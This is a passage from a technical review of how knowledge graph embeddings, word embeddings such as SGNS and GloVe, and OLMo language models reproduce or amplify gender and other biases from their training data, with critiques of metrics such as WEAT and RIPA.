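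Radstok and colleagues attribute the larger errors to greater variance, because there were more people to predict. They point out that DistMult, which they think can represent the graph better, had smaller errors. Some increase is to be expected, since a random list of 100 footballers would typically miss the women's share by about one percentage point when that share is 0.9%, but by five when it is 49.5%.

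However, TransE's error for footballers was 42 points, and its errors for all five occupations went in the same direction, which random selection would rarely produce. The list of writers also contains 74 women, but the paper counts only 59 women among the writers in the balanced data, so TransE did more than rank the known female writers above the male ones. Variance between training runs is harder to rule out, because a single run could shift all the women's vectors together, and the paper reports only one set of predictions for each algorithm and graph.

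By the researchers' criterion, an algorithm reflects its data if it consistently over-predicts one sex only in the unbalanced graph. If it does so in both graphs, either it is inherently biased or it has picked up a bias in the data that their analysis missed. TransE predicted too many women for every occupation in both versions of Wikidata12k, so one of those two explanations should apply, and the researchers can't conclude that TransE merely reflects the measured shares.

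Of the two explanations, an overlooked bias in the data seems more likely. When adding women, the researchers preferred those whose types of facts already appeared in the graph and whose facts pointed to entities already there. The added women may therefore have looked more typical of their occupations than the men. Adding men by the same procedure would test this. A general tendency of TransE to overpredict women is less likely, because in a similar experiment on DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, it predicted 45.0% women among athletes, compared with 57.1% in the balanced data.

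The predictions still depend on the algorithm, or at least on the training run. After training on the same balanced graph, TransE predicted 91.9% women among footballers and DistMult predicted 50.0%. DistMult isn't always closer to the data, though. For the DBpedia athletes, it predicted only 22.0% women, which was much further from the data than TransE's prediction.

### Comparing embeddings with language models

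Schwertmann and colleagues asked whether link predictors that use a language model are more biased than those that learn only from the graph. They built a dataset of 3.1 million Wikidata facts about people and trained TransE, DistMult, RotatE and two versions of SimKGC, which adapts the language model BERT to read descriptions of entities. They took each model's top prediction for a person's occupation, rather than listing the most likely people for an occupation, and grouped the results into eight common occupations and "other".

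They concluded that SimKGC was more biased than the other models, meaning that its predictions were further from equal numbers of men and women. Among the people each model predicted to have an occupation, the average gap between the shares of men and women was 0.57 and 0.54 for the two versions of SimKGC, 0.51 for TransE, 0.47 for DistMult and 0.32 for RotatE. But the same gap in the test data was about 0.67, so all five models reduced the imbalance rather than amplifying it, and SimKGC stayed closest to the data.

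For the second version of SimKGC, the researchers compared the predictions with the data themselves. Women made up 23% of the predictions on average and 15% of the data, but the first figure gives every occupation equal weight, while the second pools people across occupations. With equal weights for both, the data figure is 17%, so the model over-predicted women by about 6 points instead of 8. Even this difference is uncertain, because the comparison includes only 149 women. The largest difference, 20 points, is for screenwriters, and the test data includes 26 male screenwriters and no female ones.

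The graph-only models also looked fair on accuracy, mainly because their accuracy was so low for both men and women. When TransE predicted one of these occupations, it was right about 4% of the time for each group. The 0.1-point gap between such low figures is weak evidence of fairness. SimKGC was right about half the time, helped by descriptions from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which usually mention what a person does.

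In their 2025 study of 21 places, Das, Soni and colleagues got much more accurate predictions by training a classifier on the vectors. With TransE, the classifier correctly assigned an occupation to an average of 90% of the men and 86% of the women who had it, and wrongly assigned it to 15% of the men and 16% of the women who did not. These rates would barely change women's share of an occupation. Suppose a test contains 80 men and 20 women who have an occupation, and the same numbers who do not. The classifier would assign the occupation to about 84 men and 20 women, so women's share would fall only from 20% to 19.5%. The averages could still hide much larger changes in individual occupations.

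### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline alone can reverse a result. Women were 13.4% of the politicians in the original Wikidata12k graph and 20.0% in TransE's predictions. Zhao and colleagues' measure treats politician as a male occupation because most of the politicians in the graph were men, so it counts the rise as a reduction in bias. But women were only 12.8% of everyone in the graph, so politician leans slightly female under Wang and Russakovsky's rule, and the same rise counts as amplification. Averaged over the five occupations, the predictions reduce bias by 0.8 points under the first rule and amplify it by 2.1 points under the second.

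Measured amplification also depends on the source of the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model choose pronouns for people in various occupations. Its amplification was 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US labour statistics. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that an image generator seemed to amplify gender bias compared with all training captions that named an occupation, but not compared with captions that left gender out, as the prompts did. In a knowledge graph, people without a recorded occupation may differ from those with one, so the gender split among recorded bankers isn't necessarily the right baseline for new predictions.

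Cut-offs differ between the studies and between occupations within the same study. Radstok and colleagues used lists of 100, which is about the number of physicists in the original graph but only 7% of the number of footballers. Short lists tend to exaggerate, so the results for these occupations aren't comparable unless the list lengths are adjusted. Schwertmann and colleagues instead took the top prediction for each person, which can favour common occupations because a rare occupation appears only if it ranks above all the common ones.

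The datasets also differ in size. Bourli's part of Wikidata had 16 million triples, while Wikidata12k had 39,000. In experiments on image recognition, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found less amplification with very large training sets. It also found less with very small ones, because a model can't amplify a bias it hasn't learned. This may be why weak link predictors can look fair.

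Training settings can have a similar effect. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that amplification can depend heavily on regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's numbers small during training. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification can also vary considerably between equally accurate training runs. None of the three knowledge graph studies reports that variation for its real graphs, so some of their disagreement could be noise.

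### Larger shares, same ranking

Embeddings can amplify shares without changing the ranking of occupations, so comparing rankings can miss the amplification. On the original Wikidata12k graph, TransE raised the women's share in all five occupations. The order from most to least female stayed the same as in the data (actor, writer, politician, physicist, footballer), except that the last two tied.

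Conversely, small differences between the data and the predictions can change the ranking without overall amplification. In the balanced graph, women were 34.7% of the writers and 33.9% of the politicians. If a model predicted 33.9% for writers and 34.7% for politicians, the two occupations would swap places, but the average share would be the same.

How closely an algorithm keeps the data's ranking of occupations can be a poor guide to how much its predictions exaggerate the data. In Bourli's results on Wikidata, TransE's projection scores had almost no correlation with the data bias scores, yet its predictions for the five most male occupations contained at most 4.4 percentage points more men than expected. On FB13, TransH largely preserved the data's ranking of British occupations, with a correlation of 0.59, but exaggerated the British share of its predictions by as much as 44 percentage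 points.

A group's share of a list also doesn't reflect the order of the names. If five of the ten people on a list are women, their share is 50% whether they come first or last, but someone who reads only the top few names will see mostly women in the first case and mostly men in the second. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) criticises fairness tests for link prediction on these grounds and proposes measuring how much exposure each group gets from its positions. Detecting this kind of amplification would require comparing a group's exposure in the predictions with its share in the data.

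## Word embeddings: corpus and vectors on one scale

Predicted shares put the data and the embedding on a common scale, but the result depends on the cut-off and the baseline. Word embeddings allow a more direct test. For skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a widely used algorithm, a formula gives the association two words' vectors would have if they reproduced the corpus exactly. Comparing this with the association in the trained vectors shows what the algorithm changed.

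### The value that the vectors should have

SGNS, part of the word2vec package, gives each word two vectors, a word vector and a context vector. It treats a word's neighbours in the text as its contexts. For each neighbour, training raises the dot product of the word's vector and the neighbour's context vector. It also draws k random context words and lowers the dot products of their context vectors with the word's vector, much as knowledge graph training uses corrupted triples. Most users then keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

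Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process should end. Suppose a word and a context occur together n times, and would occur together m times by chance. If s is the product of their vectors, the pair contributes

n log σ(s) + k m log σ(−s)

to the quantity that training tries to maximise, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The first term favours a high s and the second a low one. The best compromise is

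s = log(n/m) − log k

The first part, log(n/m), is the pair's PMI. If the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair to reach its best value, multiplying the word vectors by the context vectors produces the matrix of PMI values, each lowered by log k. SGNS therefore factorises this matrix without ever calculating it.

An invented corpus has a million word-context pairs. "Nurse" is the word in 1,000 of them, "she" is the context in 10,000 and "he" is the context in 30,000. By chance, "nurse" would occur 10 times with "she" and 30 times with "he", but the actual counts are 80 and 60. The PMI is therefore log 8 = 2.08 for "she" and log 2 = 0.69 for "he". With k = 5, the products should be log 5 lower, at 0.47 and −0.92. The difference between them, 1.39, is the PMI-based bias score. It equals log 4 because "nurse" is four times as likely near "she" as near "he", and it would be the same for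 any k.

The formula also determines which data score to use for SGNS, because the training objective leads to a log ratio. In TransE and ComplEx, there is no such reason to prefer a difference of shares over a ratio.

### Reconstruction error

The vectors used in practice are too short to reproduce the PMI matrix exactly. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had 189,533 different words, which gave a matrix of about 36 billion cells. The reconstruction error is the difference between a cell and the corresponding product of vectors. With k = 5, the training objective was 39% from its optimum for vectors of 100 numbers, 36% for 500 numbers and 7% for 1,000.

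Frequent word pairs count for more in the objective, so SGNS fits them better than rare ones. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which the error averaged zero and varied less for pairs with more co-occurrences. Such errors would scatter words randomly around their corpus values, without making any group of words more male or more female.

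Newer theory suggests that the error may also have a systematic part. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 result that algorithms like SGNS learn the strongest patterns in a matrix close to the PMI matrix. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), longer vectors can hold more patterns, and the added ones are progressively finer. Short vectors would therefore keep what a word shares with many others and lose some of what is specific to it. For example, "housekeeper" might be placed close to other words for domestic work, many of them strongly associated with women, even if its own counts are less one-sided.

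### The relational inner product association

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the corpus with the vectors using a measure they call the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word w and a gendered pair such as x = "man" and y = "woman", it is

RIPA = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

which is how far the word's vector extends in the direction from "woman" to "man". It is essentially the projection that Bourli used for occupations, with a sign for the direction of the bias. For several pairs at once, the general definition uses the main direction that their differences share.

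The corpus value is what RIPA would be with no reconstruction error:

corpus value = (1/√λ) × log[ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ] / √(−csPMI(x, y) + α)

Here csPMI(x, y) is the PMI of the two gendered words plus the logarithm of the probability that they occur together. The square root and λ convert the log ratio into the units of the vectors. For example, if csPMI is −10, λ is 1 and α is −1, the square root is 3. A word four times as likely to occur near x as near y then has a corpus value of ln(4)/3 = 1.39/3 = 0.46.

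Besides perfect reconstruction, the formula requires that each word's context vector be its word vector multiplied by the same number, λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues make this assumption because RIPA uses only word vectors, whereas the PMI matrix comes from multiplying word vectors by context vectors. They set λ to 1 based on earlier research. They set α to −1, which they call an estimate, because that value made the formula best fit the distances between their gendered words.

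### Which words became more gendered

The researchers trained SGNS on Wikipedia and averaged each word's RIPA over ten gendered pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". They averaged the corpus values over the same pairs and compared the absolute values of the two averages. The table gives the results for three groups of words.

| Group | Words | Corpus | Vectors | Change |
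|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | 0.291 |
| Gender-stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | 0.197 |
| Random other words | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The random words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the corpus (p = 0.84). Stereotyped words and words gendered by definition were each roughly twice as gendered in the vectors (p < 0.001 for both). Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that SGNS amplifies the gender bias of these two groups but does not change that of most words.

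The claim about "most words" needs a qualification, because the random words all occurred at least 10,000 times. Valentini and colleagues published word counts for another copy of Wikipedia, in which only about 5% of the words with at least 100 occurrences were that frequent. Reconstruction error is larger for rare pairs, so the result may not hold for the other 95%.

The claim of amplification also depends on the estimated constants, λ and α. Other values of these constants would raise or lower all the corpus values by about the same factor. If the true corpus values were twice as large, the stereotyped words would have become slightly less gendered in the vectors, and the random words would have lost half their bias. SGNS treated the groups differently whatever the constants are, and this difference is what matters for a ranking.

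The choice of words may also exaggerate the effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the stereotyped words from a list of biased analogies, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues had compiled that list in 2016 by searching an embedding. Words that stand out as gendered in one embedding will tend to be gendered in another if the algorithm has similar effects on both. A list of occupations compiled without using an embedding would probably show less amplification.

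#### First-order and second-order similarity

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they often occur together, and second-order similarity if they occur with the same other words. Toronto and Melbourne are close in an embedding because both are cities that appear in similar contexts, even if few texts mention them together. In the same way, "king" can end up closer to "man" than it would be based on their co-occurrences alone. This explanation fits the theory about short vectors, but the researchers did not test it separately.

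In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) looked at which shared contexts contribute most to making an occupation look female or male. For "nurse", the largest contributions on the female side came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". On the male side, "billionaire" and "banker" were among the largest contributors for "CEO". An occupation can therefore look male partly because it resembles other occupations that occur near male words.

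But second-order similarity doesn't always increase the measured bias. Rekabsaz and colleagues also estimated first-order associations by multiplying SGNS's word vectors by its context vectors. By this measure, "nurse" and "housekeeper" were more female than by the usual similarity between word vectors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation for the amplification, because both measures came from the trained embedding, so neither measures how far the embedding had moved from the corpus. The researchers also rescaled each measure by its own highest and lowest values, which makes the sizes hard to compare.

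They prefer first-order measures because these agree better with the share of women in US occupations. For SGNS, the correlation with census data was 0.70 with the first-order measure and 0.65 with the second-order one. They report the same advantage for every type of embedding, but in their table the second-order measure did better for GloVe, which fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, on one of the two sets of job statistics (0.61 against 0.57). Valentini and colleagues found hardly any difference in a similar test, with correlations of 0.71 for SGNS and GloVe and 0.69 for PMI. Agreement with workforce data doesn't show which measure describes the corpus better.

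As with schools and football clubs in a knowledge graph, the shared contexts come from the data, and the algorithm and the number of dimensions in its vectors determine how far those contexts override a word's own counts.

### What happens to the order

SGNS changed the ranking of words because it treated groups of words differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues published values for twelve words, which the table ranks from most female to most male. Negative values indicate a female association.

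| Word | Corpus | Vectors | Rank in corpus | Rank in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −0.365 | −0.826 | 1 | 3 |
| Hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 | 2 | 5 |
| Nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | 3 | 1 |
| Mom | −0.163 | −0.648 | 4 | 4 |
| Doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | 5 | 6 |
| Housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | 6 | 2 |
| Architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | 7 | 10 |
| Calf | −0.039 | 0.027 | 8 | 8 |
| Speed | 0.036 | −0.005 | 9 | 7 |
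| King | 0.058 | 0.200 | 10 | 11 |
| Dad | 0.125 | 0.217 | 11 | 12 |
| Ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 | 12 | 9 |

Of the 66 pairs of words, 13 are in a different order in the vectors than in the corpus, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.61. "Hormonal" and "nurse" are both more female in the vectors, but "nurse" changed so much more that it went from less female than "hormonal" and "queen" to more female than both. "Ballpark" is the most male word in the corpus, but in the vectors it is less male than "architect", which leans slightly female in the corpus.

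The four occupations also changed order. "Doctor" and "housekeeper" were almost equally female in the corpus, but in the embeddings "housekeeper" became seven times as female while "doctor" lost more than half its bias. The gap between "nurse" and "doctor" grew from 0.055 to 0.988. So a ranking of occupations alone could change too, although four examples are too few to separate systematic change from random reconstruction error.

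These results are stronger evidence than the Wikidata rankings that the embedding alters the biases in its training data, because the corpus value estimates what the same measure would give without reconstruction error. But the comparison uses only one trained embedding, so it doesn't separate the effect of SGNS from retraining noise for individual words.

### Objections to WEAT and to RIPA

Most earlier research had used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, such as science and arts terms, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female terms. Similarity is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. For each target word w, one calculates

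s(w) = average cosine with male terms − average cosine with female terms

and the effect size is

(average s of science terms − average s of arts terms) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Ethayarajh and colleagues raise two objections, one of which concerns dividing by vector length. In SGNS, the squared length of a word's vector rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose "door" has the same dot product with "he" as with "she", and so no bias. If "he" is more frequent, its vector is longer, and dividing by that length brings its cosine with "door" closer to zero. WEAT's word score then shows a bias for "door" that is not in the PMI matrix.

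They add that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because male and female terms tend to be about equally frequent. In Wikipedia, "boy" and "girl" are roughly equal (124,326 and 141,616 occurrences in Valentini and colleagues' counts), but "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million.

They also object that researchers can choose attribute words to get the result they want. "Door" is more male than "curtain" with the attribute words "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "man" and "woman". The effect size has the maximum magnitude, 2, in both cases. With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' scores, so the effect size must be 2 or −2 however small the difference is.

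The sensitivity to attribute words is a real problem, but the rest of this example is rather unfair to WEAT. Ordinary tests use several target words on each side, so the effect size can vary. The example's results look highly significant only because two words can be assigned to two sides in just two ways, so every p-value is either 0 or 0.5.

RIPA has a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect on it. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this claim on 320 professions and found that the direction of the bias changed for 91 of them, or 28%. "Surgeon" was male with "he" and "she" but female with "man" and "woman". Across ten gendered pairs, agreement on the direction was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for the cosine measure,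 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The two measures agreed with each other at 0.83 when they used the same pair, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice of formula.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the bias found in word embeddings is an artefact of the measures. This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks professions from the vectors alone, but less serious for comparing the corpus with the vectors, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same ten word pairs for both. Some of the disagreement between pairs may also be in the corpus, since a text can mention surgeons near "he" more often than near "she" without doing the same for "man" and "woman".

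Reporting the range over many pairs is a sensible precaution. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) does this by giving the lowest, median and highest RIPA for each word. It also notes that some associations have no natural pairs, which limits RIPA's use outside gender.

### Tracing the bias to documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, compared WEAT effect sizes in New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 with those in GloVe vectors trained on the same articles. To measure WEAT in the corpus itself, they gave each word a vector of its PMI with every context word, replacing negative values with zero (positive PMI, or PPMI). Over 2,000 random sets of words, the GloVe and PPMI effect sizes had a correlation of 0.85 (r² = 0.725).

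This is good evidence that biases transfer from the corpus to the vectors, but not that the vectors amplify them. Some of the remaining 27.5% of the variation is noise from retraining, since the effect size for science, arts and gender averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. Second-order similarity probably explains less of the remaining variation than of the gap that Ethayarajh and colleagues found, because cosines between PPMI vectors already reflect shared contexts.

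The researchers then looked for the documents responsible for the bias. They used influence functions, as Du and colleagues did for TransE, to estimate how removing each document would change the effect size. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained GloVe several times. The estimated and actual changes had an r² of at least 0.985.

Removing 1,000 well-chosen articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association of science with men and arts with women. Of 40 sets of articles chosen to change the bias, 38 changed it significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. The articles that reduced the bias included one about the obstacles facing women in astronomy, while those that increased it included obituaries of male scientists.

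The 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe make up less than 1% of the corpus, but removing them also reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. The effect size in the PPMI matrix fell too. Most of this bias must therefore depend on the text, even if the algorithm adds to it.

But co-occurrence counts did not fully predict which documents most affected GloVe's bias. In a smaller corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that contributed most to the bias in the PPMI matrix reduced GloVe's effect size by 4%, while removing the ten that influence functions picked for GloVe reduced it by 40%. Some of the most influential New York Times articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts terms but none of the terms themselves, so they must have affected the bias through shared contexts.

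Part of the effect comes from WEAT, which gives every word in a set the same weight. "Hers" counts as much as "her", although "her" is about 650 times as frequent in Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus. A few documents can change a rare word's vector a lot, and with it the average for the whole set. Many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are each the rarest word in their set.

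### Word frequency and shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues found a gender bias that comes from word frequency rather than from the associations in the text. For every word in Wikipedia with at least 100 occurrences, they calculated its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. Frequent words were closer to the male words in both SGNS and GloVe, and in GloVe rare words were also closer to the female words.

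To test whether this pattern arose because frequent words appear in more male contexts, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, trained new embeddings, and averaged the results over five shuffles. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its associations, so an accurate measure should find no bias. Frequent words still scored as male, with large effects for words occurring about 10,000 times or more, and rare words still scored as female in GloVe.

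The PMI measure showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the original or the shuffled text. It leaned slightly male at all frequencies, but a constant lean doesn't affect a ranking. A bias that grows with frequency does, because it moves common words past rare ones.

#### Algorithm or metric?

Valentini and colleagues attribute the effect to the metric, and the results do show that a bias measure based on cosines can indicate a gender bias where none exists. Their follow-up, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the algorithm is also responsible. The two directions in which vectors from shuffled text varied most were both closely related to word frequency. Frequent words resembled each other even though they had nothing else in common. The pattern appeared in all 78 combinations of settings that they tried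 for SGNS, GloVe and a third algorithm, FastText, and also when they used distance instead of the cosine.

Fitting the PMI matrix doesn't require this pattern. In shuffled text, every PMI is close to zero apart from noise, so SGNS could in principle come very close to its optimum by giving all words the same vector. Training must therefore have added the information about frequency. This information then shows up as an apparent gender bias in the bias measure, because "he" is more frequent than "she" and so its vector is more similar to those of other frequent words.

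The algorithms have no built-in bias toward men, so if "she" were the more common pronoun, the embeddings would presumably associate frequent words with women. Neither study tested RIPA, which avoids dividing by the lengths of individual word vectors. But frequency also affects the direction of the vectors, so it may affect RIPA too.

#### Reversing a ranking by removing "he"

The follow-up also tested how changing only a word's frequency affects a ranking. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word's frequency fell from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000, while "she" stayed at over 3 million. Because the deletions were random, the words near "he" remained typical of the original text. A ranking by PMI would therefore change only through noise, although the noise for individual words could be considerable with 10,000 occurrences of "he".

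They then measured the gender bias of 4,384 words in the new embeddings. The effect was strongest in GloVe, where frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the less frequent one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, all the words eventually scored as female. In SGNS, the change was mostly limited to very frequent words.

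Here the embedding reorders a list while the associations in the data stay the same. The researchers got similar results for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor", so the problem isn't specific to gender. Wikidata also has far more facts about men than about women, and a similar effect could move common occupations towards male in a knowledge graph embedding. Nobody has shown that it does, and TransE and ComplEx train differently from word embeddings.

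For text, Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing male and female words of similar average frequency, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match. Both methods are harder with long word lists, because balancing one pair of words can unbalance another.

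## Language models and search: comparing current systems with their data

Anyone with a word embedding's training corpus can count how often "nurse" appears near "she" and compare the count with the embedding's single vector for "nurse". This comparison is much harder for a language model, which computes a new vector each time a word appears, based on the words around it. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, measured how female or male the vectors for first names were, and found that a name's vector became more female near "nurse" and more male near "comedian". Because an occupation has no single vector to rank either, researchers often score whole sentences or generated text instead.

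The training data are also vast, and companies rarely release the data for their commercial models. Much of the research therefore uses OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and many intermediate versions of its models. Counting everything in the data still takes a lot of computation, because Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo models, has about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

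Pre-training on a corpus produces a base model, which developers then train on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and often on tasks whose answers software can check. The balance of the data can change from one stage to the next. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified samples of OLMo 2's training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than 90% were neutral, but there were 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pre-training data and 12 in the supervised fine-tuning data. A ranking from the pre-training corpus alone therefore leaves out some of the data used to train the finished model.

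### From the corpus to generated text

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the Dolma corpus with the model OLMo 7B by measuring women's share of the gendered text about each of 220 occupations. For the corpus, they sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned it. For the base model, they wrote 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations of each under four sampling settings. They kept only texts with words for only one gender. They also tested two later versions of the model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one ("Instruct") with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

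In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The table shows how women's share in each model's output differed from their share in the corpus, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base model | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | −6.2 | 16.5 | 46.2 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | 7.1 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
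| Cleaning | 2.7 | 11.2 | 29.3 |
| All occupations | −8.5 | 10.5 | 27.1 |

The base model's text leaned more male than the corpus, although its gender shares correlated strongly with those in the corpus. Women appeared more often in the later versions' text than in the corpus, and the correlation between their gender shares and the corpus's was moderate to low.

The 8.5 points may overstate the base model's amplification, because the counting rules differed. A sentence such as "she called a plumber" counts as female in the corpus, although it doesn't indicate the plumber's gender, whereas the generated texts mostly describe the worker. Leaving out texts with both male and female words also favours the majority. If every text had two gendered words and each had an independent 30% chance of being female, women's share of the remaining texts would be 16%. Real texts tend to stay with one person,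 so the actual effect is probably much smaller, but it would still increase the measured amplification.

The Instruct model also changed the order of the sectors. In the corpus, business and finance was about as male as installation and repair (26 and 27 points from an even split). Instruct raised women's share by 46 points in business and finance but by only 7 in installation and repair. The counting rules were the same for both sectors, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The prompts could explain some of it, since the base model continued unfinished sentences while the later versions answered requests to describe a person.

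Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a similar test on the newer OLMo 3, using stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't give the worker's gender, the odds of a story about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's stories had been about women, the last figure would mean that 76% were after reinforcement learning. The confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap (1.72 to 3.11 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the evidence is much stronger for the first increase than for the later ones. Here too, the prompt changed between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

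The fine-tuning data don't seem to explain the jump. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Thaler and colleagues suggested that more balanced data could explain the increase in their models, but the supervised fine-tuning data they checked were still 61% male. Later training can apparently change associations in ways that simple word counts don't predict.

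Male-dominated occupations such as carpenter remained the least likely to get a female character, and Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes persist. However, their regression estimates a single change in odds for all 15 occupations at each stage, so it can't detect whether some occupations changed rank.

### Correlating the corpus with the model during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The checkpoints cover every training stage of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the pre-training of Pythia 1B, an older open model.

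Tests of bias in language models can use pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other its opposite, for example by calling the people of Italy lazy or diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,677 pairs, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46% before training, 58% after the first 7% of pre-training, and 60% both at the end of pre-training and after all the later stages.

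To test whether the preferences follow the corpus, the researchers calculated for each pair

PMI difference = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

where two words occur together if they are within 40 words of each other. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as "diligent" does, but is also twice as common overall. With logarithms to base 2, as in the study, the difference is log 4 − log 2 = 1, so the corpus favours the stereotype. The counts came from a sample of OLMo 2's pre-training data and from the first 21 billion tokens of Pythia's.

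They then calculated a partial Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings after removing the influence of other variables:

1. Rank the pairs by PMI difference, by bias score and by each of four control variables. The controls are the frequency of the words being compared that both sentences share (here "Italy"), the difference and the sum of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. All the frequencies are logarithms of corpus counts.
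2. Predict the PMI ranks from the control ranks with a linear regression, and keep the prediction errors.
3. Do the same for the bias ranks.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

A positive result means that the model's stereotyped preference tends to be stronger for pairs with a stronger stereotype in the corpus, beyond what word frequency and length explain.

The benchmark scores show why such controls are needed. Before any training, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 57% of the gender pairs but only 21% of the religion pairs. These results can't come from training text. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so the results presumably depend on how the sentences divide into tokens.

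At the start of training, there was no correlation between corpus and model. From step 2,000 onwards, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2's pre-training, the correlation was positive and significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on CrowS-Pairs and on a second benchmark, StereoSet. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply at first, then stayed fairly stable for the rest of pre-training and largely persisted through the later stages. The model also got better at predicting text in general over the same early period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together.

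With 1,677 pairs, a correlation of only about 0.05 would be statistically significant. The correlation also cannot reach 1, because each pair's bias score is defined as either 1 or 0, which gives the bias ranking only two levels. If a model preferred the stereotype in the 60% of pairs where the corpus favoured it most, and in no others, the ordinary Spearman correlation would still be only about 0.85.

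#### Advantages over rank deviation

A rank correlation avoids several problems with the rank deviation used in the Wikidata study. It averages zero for unrelated rankings regardless of the list's length, uses every item instead of the top 20, and is negative when the model reverses the corpus ranking. Training checkpoints allow another test, because an untrained model's ranking should not correlate with the corpus ranking. Das and colleagues could have run the same test by ranking occupations with the random vectors from before training.

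For Wikidata, one could correlate the ratio of shares with the nudge score while controlling for the number of people in each occupation and the number of facts about it. If the correlation rose, popularity would explain some of the disagreement between the two rankings. It would be wise to report the correlation without controls as well. If an algorithm moves common occupations towards male, as some word embeddings do with common words, controlling for frequency hides an effect the comparison is supposed to detect.

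Even with controls, however, a correlation can't show amplification.

#### Different seeds and different corpora

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and 25 larger models that differed in their training data. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across seeds and 1.8 across datasets. On StereoSet, the standard deviations were 0.8 and 1.1. If the larger models are as sensitive to the seed as the smaller ones, about half of the variance between datasets could come from the seed rather than the data.

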